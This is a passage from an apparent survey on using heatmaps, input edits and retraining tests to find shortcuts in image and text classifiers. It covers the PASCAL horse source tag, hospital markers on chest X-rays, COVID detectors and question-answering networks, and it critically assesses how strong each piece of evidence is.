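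In one example, the controller attended to the vehicle in front while the car slowed. The aligned versions produced explanations about the car in front, but the rationalising version produced one about the car turning right. Alignment should make this sort of difference, but it is hard to find when averaged over many clips. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues had three judges rate the explanations for 250 stretches of video, and counted an explanation as correct if at least two judges did. Weak alignment reached 66.0%, rationalisation 64.0% and strong alignment 62.4%. With a sample of this size, each rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Weak alignment also did best, by a clearer margin, on automatic scores that compare the wording with the human explanations. On one of them it scored 69.5, against 62.0 for rationalisation.

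Both kinds of evaluation measure whether the explanation is plausible. A judge can tell that "because the light is red" suits the video, but not whether the controller braked for the light. An explanation could even be rated lower for being faithful. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment, the version most closely tied to the controller, scored lowest because the controller attends to places where there could be a stop sign, which confuses the text generator when there is none.

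These networks are small and old. A current driving model can give far more fluent reasons, but those reasons need checking just as much. If the text gives the car in front as the reason for braking, one can remove that car from the video, leave the speed reading unchanged, and see whether the model still brakes. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues' ratings include no such test, so they don't show whether any of the three versions gave the controller's actual reasons.

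## Heatmap searches through image collections and medical scans

In the captioning studies, Hendricks and colleagues knew before they made any heatmaps that the word "woman" should depend on the person, and they had outlines of the people to check the maps against. There is no such outline for a cue that nobody suspects, so someone has to look through heatmaps until something seems odd. For a public photo collection, that can easily mean thousands of heatmaps. Software can reduce this work by grouping the maps so that a person looks at only a few from each group. Another approach is to have people label neurons inside the network instead of looking through its pictures.

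### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-known find came from inspecting heatmaps by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, and the other was a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL pictures. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain a horse, for example, above those that don't. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% and the neural network 81.6%. The Fisher vector classifier scored only 47.6% on cows and 49.6% on sheep, which in hindsight was a hint of a problem. But the neural network also did better on horses than on cows or sheep, so it's unlikely that anyone would have found the tag that the Fisher vector classifier was relying on from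 the scores alone.

The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner. When the researchers examined the photographs, they found a source tag at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse pictures, which all came from one online collection about horses. People had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tag.

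Editing pictures confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture made the classifier miss the horse, and pasting one onto the Ferrari made it detect a horse. Across the test set, the classifier also detected a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it. By contrast, removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output.

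However, four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, so the tag can't explain most of the classifier's success with horses. A 2026 experiment with planted shortcuts (described in a later section) also challenges the usual interpretation of the watermark example.

Lapuschkin and colleagues think the classifier's design made the tag easy to learn. The classifier divides each picture into eight overlapping areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters) and computes a separate block of features for each. Some features therefore respond almost only to a mark that always sits in the same corner. The neural network had already learned from ImageNet what zebras and sorrel horses look like, so the tag was less useful to it.

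### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Reading maps by hand doesn't scale, so the same paper introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which looks for groups of similar heatmaps. The researchers ran it separately for each model and each kind of object, as follows:

1. Make an LRP heatmap for every test picture of the class.
2. Shrink each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell, so that all maps have the same size. (Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.)
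3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps. Set $w_{ij}=1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 if they don't.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ holds the $w_{ij}$ and $D$ has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are.
5. Assign the maps to groups with an ordinary clustering algorithm, which works on the eigenvectors of $L$, and give a person examples from each group to inspect.

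Step 4 works because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups that have no links between them. Suppose there are four maps, and the only links are between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between maps 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called an eigengap, still points to two groups. Real heatmaps are usually like this second case. The researchers rescaled $L$ so that they could compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

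A small second eigenvalue suggests that a model has more than one way of recognising a class, so researchers can rank the classes by this number and inspect those with the smallest values first. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" ranked first and "boat" second, with a clear gap between them and the remaining classes. The heatmaps for "boat" highlighted the water, and the boats themselves often counted as evidence against "boat". When the researchers gave the classifier an image of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane".

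The horse maps fell into four groups, which the researchers interpret as four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the tag in upright pictures
- detecting hurdles and other parts of a riding competition
- detecting the tag in wide pictures

The researchers already knew about the tag before they used SpRAy, but recovering a known cue is a useful check on the method. Grouping the photographs themselves, or the neural network's maps, produced only one main group, so the groups in the Fisher vector classifier's maps reflect how that classifier works and not just which photographs look alike.

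The tag probably appears as two groups because SpRAy compares maps position by position, and the tag lands in different cells in upright and wide pictures. A cue whose position varied from picture to picture might form no group, and a cue in only a handful of pictures would be easy to miss.

The evidence for the hurdles is weaker than the evidence for the tag. Both models recognized a larger share of the horses in pictures with hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, and that the neural network did better because these pictures show horses from the front in mid-jump. They base this on the neural network's heatmaps, which highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the heatmaps are faithful. Painting out the hurdles would be a more direct test.

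### The aeroplane padding

SpRAy did discover something new in the neural network. One small group of aeroplane maps was hot on exactly the strips that the researchers had added at the top and bottom of the picture. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had shrunk each photograph and filled the missing space by repeating the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this produces plain blue strips. The researchers had earlier read maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the pattern.

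They tested the padding by filling the strips in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, followed by random plain colours and then plain sky blue. On pictures without an aeroplane, sky-blue strips raised the score. The increase was larger in about 3,800 wide pictures, where the strips are at the top and bottom, than in about 900 upright ones, where they are at the sides. This fits the heatmaps, which were hotter at the top and bottom.

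The network therefore uses the padding, but not as its main evidence. Most of the relevance in its aeroplane maps lies on the aeroplane. The results are average changes in score, so we can't tell from them how many pictures the network would get wrong because of the padding.

### Labelling neurons instead of pictures

ImageNet has a thousand classes with about 1,300 training pictures each, too many to examine one by one. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people to label neurons instead. They used an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on pictures with small changes designed to fool it. Earlier work had found that neurons in such networks often respond to things people can recognise.

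The last layer before the output has 2,048 neurons, and the score for each class is a weighted sum of their activations. The importance of neuron $j$ for class $i$ is its average contribution to that sum,

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j},$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the neuron's average activation on pictures that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is its weight. Singla and Feizi took the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of a neuron and a class.

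Five paid workers judged each pair. They saw the five pictures that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the regions it responded to, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it even more. The altered versions help when a heatmap covers several things at once. In one example, the heatmap covered a cougar and some wires, but the altered picture exaggerated only the wires. The workers then decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

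For 160 of the 1,160 pairs, most workers chose a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi call these features spurious and found them in 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. To check that the labels held beyond the five pictures, Singla and Feizi had other workers compare the strongest and weakest examples among 65 pictures per neuron. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most of these workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing.

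To find out whether ordinary networks depend on the same features as the adversarially trained one, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the heatmaps marked. They chose noise over black patches because the unfamiliarity of a black patch might itself lower accuracy. Without noise, a standard network, ResNet-50, recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any one of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to a feature of the duck itself, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

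The drake is an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, at least one spurious feature mattered more than at least one feature of the object, by a margin of 20% or more. This criterion is lenient because one unimportant part of the object is enough to meet it. Across four standard networks, noise on the spurious features lowered accuracy about as much as noise on the object's features.

Workers made these discoveries using the heatmaps, and the tests with noise confirmed some of them. But the 93 classes can't be used to estimate how common shortcuts are in ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi chose mainly classes on which networks do especially well or badly. A feature also counts as "spurious" if it simply isn't part of the object, so using it isn't always a mistake.

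### Pretrained models and the similarity of two pictures

Many systems now start from a pretrained model that learned without class labels. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and other people train their own classifiers on those lists. If the pretrained model relies on the wrong things, every classifier that uses it may do so too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a preprint, looked for such problems. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.)

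A pretrained model has no class score to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained why it treats two pictures as similar. If $\Phi(x)$ is the list of numbers for picture $x$, the similarity of two pictures is the product $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$. Their method, BiLRP, makes an LRP heatmap for each number $\Phi_k$ in both pictures and combines them:

$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')).$$

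The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one map by every entry of the other. The result gives a score to each pair of patches, one from each picture. The software then draws a line between the two patches in each of the pairs that contribute most.

#### COVID scans

One experiment used PubMedCLIP, a pretrained model for medical images, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive scans came from a GitHub collection of images from many sources, while most of the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the positive and negative classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly but wrongly reported COVID in 40% of the negative GitHub scans. That percentage is imprecise because it is based on only 25 scans, but it is far too high for a diagnostic tool.

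The BiLRP maps attributed the similarity between pairs of COVID scans to text printed on both. This could explain the false positives if negative scans from GitHub carry similar text. The error rates show that the classifier does badly within one source, but they don't show that the text is the cause, because scans from the two sources differ in many other ways.

#### Logos and fish

The evidence is better for CLIP, the general model behind PubMedCLIP, which learned by matching internet pictures with their accompanying text. For two pictures of garbage trucks, the BiLRP map linked the logos in their corners. Earlier work had found that classifiers use logos to recognise garbage trucks, and the map suggested that CLIP had the same problem. Kauffmann and colleagues then inserted a logo into every test picture. CLIP's accuracy on eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, compared with a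 fall from 83.8% to 83.2% for a network trained with labels. When they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy on the pictures with logos was 85.0%. Both results support the map.

In pictures of people holding fish, the heatmaps of three pretrained models highlighted the people. When the test set was limited to pictures with people, with equal numbers of each kind of fish, the accuracy of one model, BarlowTwins, fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. This is weaker evidence than the logo test because it compares different photographs, and pictures with people may be harder for other reasons.

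#### A defect detector

The last example is a simple defect detector, not a neural network. It compares a new picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of flawless products and reports a defect if the difference is large. An ordinary heatmap of this detector looks mostly reassuring because the hottest pixels lie on the actual defects, though some relevance is spread over the background.

Kauffmann and colleagues also split the relevance by how fine the patterns were, from broad shading to fine grain, and found that much of the background relevance came from the finest patterns. To test this, they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out fine grain. The scores for all products fell, so the share of faulty products that passed as flawless rose from 4% to 26%.

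The F1 scores below combine missed defects and false alarms into one number, where 1 is the best possible. The repair for both detectors was to blur the pictures first.

| Model | Change to the pictures | Before | After | After, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, accuracy on trucks | Logo on every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| Simple defect detector, F1 | Smoother shrinking | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
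| PatchCore (a neural detector), F1 | Smoother shrinking | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The defect results cover only five of the fifteen product types, the ones on which the simple detector did best. Even so, someone could easily have concluded from a heatmap of pixels alone that the detector was safe to use.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Marks on chest X-rays were a known hazard well before the PubMedCLIP experiment. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, but in only 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. Recognising the hospital would therefore help a network a lot in predicting the label.

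The AUC is the probability that a network gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from both together, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Its AUC was also only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone.

The combined score can be higher than both of its parts because the combined test also compares scans from different hospitals. In about 73% of its possible pairs of one scan with pneumonia and one without, the scan with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan gets all of these pairs right. In another 25%, both scans are from the same hospital, so this rule does no better than chance. That gives an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech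 and colleagues tried the rule, which doesn't use the images, and got 0.861.

To find out whether the training data caused the problem, the researchers made five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
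|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about equally well everywhere. The more the rates differed, the better it did on scans from the hospitals it was trained on, but its Indiana scores were lower with every unequal split than with equal rates. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the scans there were pneumonia cases, but the pattern is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

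The heatmaps only illustrated this. They came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital, not from the pneumonia network. It named the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. Some of the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left or right, but the token stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average of each map. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in a map were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Covering the token would therefore probably not have removed the shortcut, and a map with one hot spot is misleading when the cue is spread over most of the picture.

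Using scans from only one hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test scans came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one kind of scan with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the scans.

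### COVID-19 and the letters on the scan

During the pandemic, many groups trained COVID detectors with positive scans from one source and negative scans from another, so anything that distinguished the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on 408 positive scans from the GitHub collection and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on scans from hospitals in and around Valencia. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did the original ones when the researchers counted a scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID in it.

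The suspicion therefore came from testing at other hospitals, and the heatmaps helped identify particular cues. They sometimes marked the lungs, but also the letters that indicate left or right, arrows, the edges of the picture and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then edited the marked regions, which the hospital study had not done. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative scan, the predicted odds of COVID rose with letters typical of positive scans and fell with those typical of negative scans. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the scan also raised the odds.

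Besides using heatmaps, they trained generative networks to make negative scans look positive and positive scans look negative. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed letters and altered the edges of the images. The COVID detectors usually classified the altered scans differently from the originals.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID. The swaps don't establish this, because they show that the letters matter but not how much of the performance they account for. The warning about outside tests is more convincing. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in data from new hospitals, so a shortcut based on either could go undetected in a test there. DeGrave and colleagues want developers to apply explanation methods before clinical use. A later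 section discusses whether clinicians can use the maps well.

A hot region is hard to interpret without edits like these. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a Grad-CAM map led to the suspicion that a COVID detector relied on the printed letter "R". One suggested reason the letter might predict COVID is that patients with the disease often lie face down, which makes it more practical to put the letter on the detector plate. This doesn't show whether the network used the letter.

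*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports heatmaps that highlighted tubes, monitor wires and annotations, but describes these only as "possibly" shortcuts. It also counts the margins of the heart among the clinically relevant regions, whereas DeGrave and colleagues treat the heart's outline as a warning sign because radiologists don't routinely use it to look for COVID. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same highlighted region is evidence of a shortcut.

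### Successful searches don't give an error rate

In almost all of these cases, researchers found something. A search that finds nothing is less likely to appear in a paper, and so is an odd heatmap that turns out not to matter when somebody edits the picture. The published cases therefore don't show how often heatmaps miss a shortcut or wrongly suggest one.

Heatmap searches do miss faults and raise false alarms. Careful people read the aeroplane maps and missed the padding, and the defect detector's pixel map highlighted the right places. Kim and Canny's driving network gives an example of false alarms, since around 60% of the regions it attended to had no effect on the steering. That figure is for attention maps in one small network, so it may be quite different for LRP or Grad-CAM on photographs.

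Singla and Feizi come closest to a systematic count, because they report all 1,160 of their pairs. But their 160 spurious features include only those that workers recognised among the five most important neurons, and spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. Looking at more neurons would probably reveal more of them. The method may also fail for cues without a location, such as a person's gender or race. Measuring how many shortcuts a search misses requires networks whose shortcuts are already known, and ordinary photo collections don't include a list of the shortcuts a network might learn from them.

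## Tests that change the input or retrain the network

Heatmaps can suggest that a network uses a particular cue, such as a copyright tag, a strip of padding or a letter on an X-ray. Researchers can test this in two ways, both of which are easy to misread. They can change the cue, keep the rest of the input the same, and measure the effect on the output, or they can retrain the network so that it should stop using the cue.

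### Removing, inserting and swapping a cue

Removing a cue tests whether the network depends on it for a particular input. If the score for "horse" drops sharply when the tag is removed, the network depended on the tag in that picture. If the score doesn't change, the network may still use the tag in pictures where the horse is hard to see.

Inserting a cue where it doesn't belong, like the tag on the Ferrari, avoids the problem of redundant evidence. But it shows only that the network can respond to the cue, not how often the cue decides the answer on ordinary pictures. Swapping cues between two inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on X-rays, keeps a letter on every altered scan, so the scans look more like those the network was trained on.

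Any edit changes more than the cue, since a pasted patch has edges and a painted-over corner is unnaturally smooth. A good test therefore includes a control edit of the same size somewhere else. Let $x_{\text{cue}}$ be a copy of the input with the cue covered, and $x_{\text{control}}$ a copy with an equally large patch covered elsewhere. The effect of the cue is then

$$E = f(x_{\text{control}}) - f(x_{\text{cue}}).$$

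In an invented example, the network gives the intact picture a score of 0.90 for "horse". Covering the tag lowers the score to 0.40, and covering the same amount of grass lowers it to 0.75. Covering the tag therefore lowers the score by 0.50, but 0.15 of that comes from covering anything at all, which leaves 0.35 for the tag.

### Blanked-out regions and missingness bias

A control patch works if covering the grass disturbs the network about as much as covering the tag. That is a reasonable assumption for one small patch, but much less safe for LIME and SHAP, which may cover half the picture at once.

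*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example from brain scans. A network correctly classified an unaltered scan as showing a tumour, but its output changed to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out parts of the scan unrelated to the tumour, which was still visible. Across many scans, the errors were mostly tumours classified as healthy, even when the black squares avoided the central area where tumours were most likely to be. Researchers call such a systematic shift missingness bias. Some heatmap methods cover patches of the image and record how much the tumour score drops, so this bias can make them mark irrelevant patches as evidence of a tumour.

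The usual measure compares how often the network predicts each class on covered and on clean inputs:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of clean inputs that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of covered ones. If a network reports a tumour on 50% of clean scans and on 20% of covered ones (invented figures), the bias is 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. It is zero when the shares stay the same.

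People have tried filling the covered parts with realistic content, training the network on covered inputs, and redesigning it so that it can skip missing parts. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which takes less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its class scores $z$ to $Wz + b$, with $W$ and $b$ chosen so that the adjusted prediction on a covered input agrees with the original prediction on the clean one. Since the bias grows with the amount covered, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction covered. On medical images, exam questions and patient records, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model, without lowering accuracy.

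There are two reasons for caution. If a black square covers the tumour, the network's prediction should shift towards "healthy", but both the measure and the correction treat that shift as an error. And a heatmap made with MCal describes the network together with its correction, which isn't quite the network somebody wanted to examine.

#### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) dealt with unfamiliar blanks in another way in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), compares attribution methods:

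1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Repeat this with the same share of pixels chosen at random.

The new network was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so a fall in accuracy must mean that the missing pixels carried information about the label, not that blanks were new to the network. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, were no better than random choice at finding such pixels.

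This is a useful result about rankings, but ROAR can't confirm that a network uses a shortcut, because it tests a retrained network instead of the original. If a classifier relies entirely on the horse tag, a faithful heatmap will rank the tag first. But after researchers blank out the tags and retrain, the new network will probably learn to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy will hardly fall, so ROAR will give the faithful heatmap a bad score. The blanks can also reveal the label. If a method marks exactly the horse, blanking it out leaves a horse-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognise.

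### Which words of a question matter

Some of these tests are easier with text, because an experimenter can replace one real word with another and still have a readable sentence. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used heatmaps over words to decide which words to replace. They mainly studied a network for visual question answering, which means answering written questions about photographs. The network answered 61.1% of the test questions correctly.

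"Did the Model Understand the Question?" (2018) used Integrated Gradients to score the words in questions put to a network about photographs. The baseline was the same photograph with an empty question, so the scores measure what each word contributes to the answer beyond the photograph alone. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the network correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The network also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking.

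Mudrakarta and colleagues followed this with two larger tests. In one, they replaced the subject of each question with a noun that usually got a low score, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The network gave the same answer as before to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. In the other, they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the network kept more than half of its accuracy. This is less striking than it seems, because the network kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all. They conclude that the network relies largely on the image, but it could also be giving a common answer such as "yes" when the question is empty.

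The heatmaps also showed that the network relied too much on generic words like "many", "what", "is" and "how", which probably indicate what type of answer to give. Mudrakarta and colleagues built meaningless phrases out of such words and put them in front of every question. For comparison, they also tried phrases made of words with low scores.

| Words added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
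| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| The three phrases above, combined | 19.0% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| The three comparison phrases, combined | 46.9% |

In the widely quoted fall in accuracy from 61.1% to 19%, the lower figure counts a question as right only if the network answers it correctly with all three phrases. With a single phrase, accuracy is about a third. Any odd opening lowers accuracy somewhat, so the comparison phrases are important. "Answer this for me" and "in not many words" both have four words, but the first lowers accuracy by 11 points and the second by 29. So the heatmaps did identify words with unusual influence. However, the phrases were written by hand and also differ in grammar, so the scores may not explain the whole gap.

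A second network, which answers questions about tables, was more clearly right for the wrong reason. Asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it picked the first row of the table, and the heatmap attributed this choice to the word "gold". The answer was right only because the table listed nations in order of medals. Changing the row order in the tables reduced the network's accuracy from 33.5% to 23%.

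The most independent check used attacks that other researchers had designed without using the heatmaps. Each attack adds a misleading sentence to a passage to try to make a network that answers questions about the passage take its answer from that sentence. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 attacks, about half of which had worked. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the heatmap had scored highly in the question, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. The heatmaps therefore helped predict which attacks would fail, though far from perfectly.

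### Screening and rewriting sentences

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of testing for text classifiers. It uses a language model instead of heatmaps to propose suspect surface patterns. The model reads training examples without their labels and writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The method then keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data.

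The main experiments use MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure selected ten patterns from 625 proposals. One is a negation such as "not" in the second sentence, which is associated with the label "contradiction". Another is that the sentences share more than two words, which is associated with "implies". Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether two language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, rely on these patterns.

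#### The screening test

A pattern can predict the label in the training data without influencing the network. The screening test therefore uses counter-examples, which contain the pattern but don't have its usual label. For example, a network that relies on negation should often predict "contradiction" for counter-examples that contain negation. The test compares how often this happens with how often the network predicts "contradiction" for examples without negation.

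The following numbers are invented. Take 1,000 sentence pairs that aren't contradictions. In 200 of them, the second sentence contains a negation, and the network says "contradiction" for 124, or 62%. It says the same for 248 of the other 800, or 31%. If negation made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be (124 + 248)/1,000 = 0.372. The two-proportion $z$ divides the difference between the rates by its standard error:

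$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.31}{\sqrt{0.372 \times 0.628 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{800}\right)}} = \frac{0.31}{0.0382} \approx 8.1.$$

The threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level is 1.64, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce a value of 8.1. But this doesn't show that the negation causes the errors, because sentences with "not" may also be longer or harder, or contain other words that push the network towards "contradiction".

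#### Rewriting the sentences

To rule out such explanations, Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model rewrite each sentence pair so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. The researchers then measure the average change in the probability of the suspect label. They count a pattern as used only if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and is statistically significant.

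All ten patterns passed the screening test on both networks, but the rewriting test confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The effect was largest for shared words, where rewriting lowered the probability of "implies" by 15 points. For three of the patterns linked to contradiction, rewriting changed BERT's output, but RoBERTa's average change was too small to count. So two networks trained on the same data can use different shortcuts, which the screening test alone would not have shown.

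The tenth pattern is a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. It had the strongest link to its label in the data, but the test didn't confirm that either network relied on it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation needn't lead to reliance. That is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it. The reported average change is 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns they confirmed for BERT. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few sentences to detect an effect.

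A negative result also depends on what the rewriting has to preserve. Ravuru and Srivastava found that words like "excellent" went with positive labels in film reviews, but removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions. Since each rewritten review had to stay positive, the language model presumably kept or added other words of praise. A network could therefore depend entirely on words of praise and still pass this test. They also acknowledge that a rewrite can't hold every other property fixed, and that they often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit for any one of them.

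### Changing one attribute of a picture

Rewriting has an equivalent for pictures. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) use an image generator to change one visible attribute at a time, so that the altered picture has no grey squares or pasted edges. Their system, Detect, is built on StyleGAN, a generator whose internal settings often correspond to things like the height of the eyebrows or the direction of the light. It works as follows:

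1. Generate a picture, for instance of a face, and run the network under test on it.
2. Use gradients to find the settings that affect the network's score most.
3. Change each of these settings separately, and keep those that lower the score by at least 40%.
4. Ask a vision-language model, which can describe pictures, whether the visible change is relevant to the task. If it isn't, count the attribute as spurious.

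Chen and colleagues tested two networks, the convolutional ResNet50 and a transformer, that decide whether a person is wearing glasses. The networks were almost equally accurate (99.7% and 99.2%), but 79% of the counted changes that lowered ResNet50's score were relevant to the task, compared with 33% for the transformer. ResNet50's spurious attributes included eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer's were mostly broad, such as face width and lighting.

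The exact percentages are less reliable. They leave out settings that mattered for only one picture, which removes about two-thirds of the transformer's cases. Some settings also seem to count as both relevant and spurious, because the two groups add up to 95 for the transformer, which had only 60 settings.

#### The comparison with SpRAy

Chen and colleagues also ran SpRAy, the method that sorts heatmaps into groups, on the glasses task. The eigenvalues suggested nine groups, but a plot of the heatmaps showed a mostly continuous cloud. The heatmaps in many groups were hot around the eyes, so nobody could tell whether the network was responding to the glasses or to something next to them. Chen and colleagues conclude that SpRAy does not reliably identify these spurious attributes.

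Eyebrows and glasses occupy nearly the same part of a face, and lighting affects all of it, so a map of locations can't separate them. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of SpRAy after finding no official code, judged its groups by eye, and didn't count how many cues it missed. The task also doesn't test some of SpRAy's strengths. For example, a source tag in the corner is easy to see in a heatmap, but Detect could find it only if the generator had learned to draw source tags.

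Detect's edits can also change more than intended. Changing the glasses may slightly alter the shading or the eyebrows, because the generator's settings are only partly independent. Realistic pictures avoid showing the network unfamiliar blanks, but they make unintended changes harder to notice.

### Training a network to use the right evidence

If a network fails because it uses the wrong evidence, making it use the right evidence should help. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) turned this idea into a training loss. Somebody marks the parts of each training input that shouldn't matter, with $A_i = 1$ for a part to avoid and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

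$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \Big( A_i\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_k \log p_k \Big)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, this trains the network to have a heatmap that is blank in the marked places. When nobody knows what to mark, the method can train several networks in turn and penalise each for using the evidence its predecessors used, so that a person can choose among them.

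Like any gradient map, the penalty can miss an input that has changed the output, because the gradient for that input can be zero. For example, if the network's response to a source tag has levelled off, the tag adds nothing to the penalty on the pictures that contain it.

#### HINT

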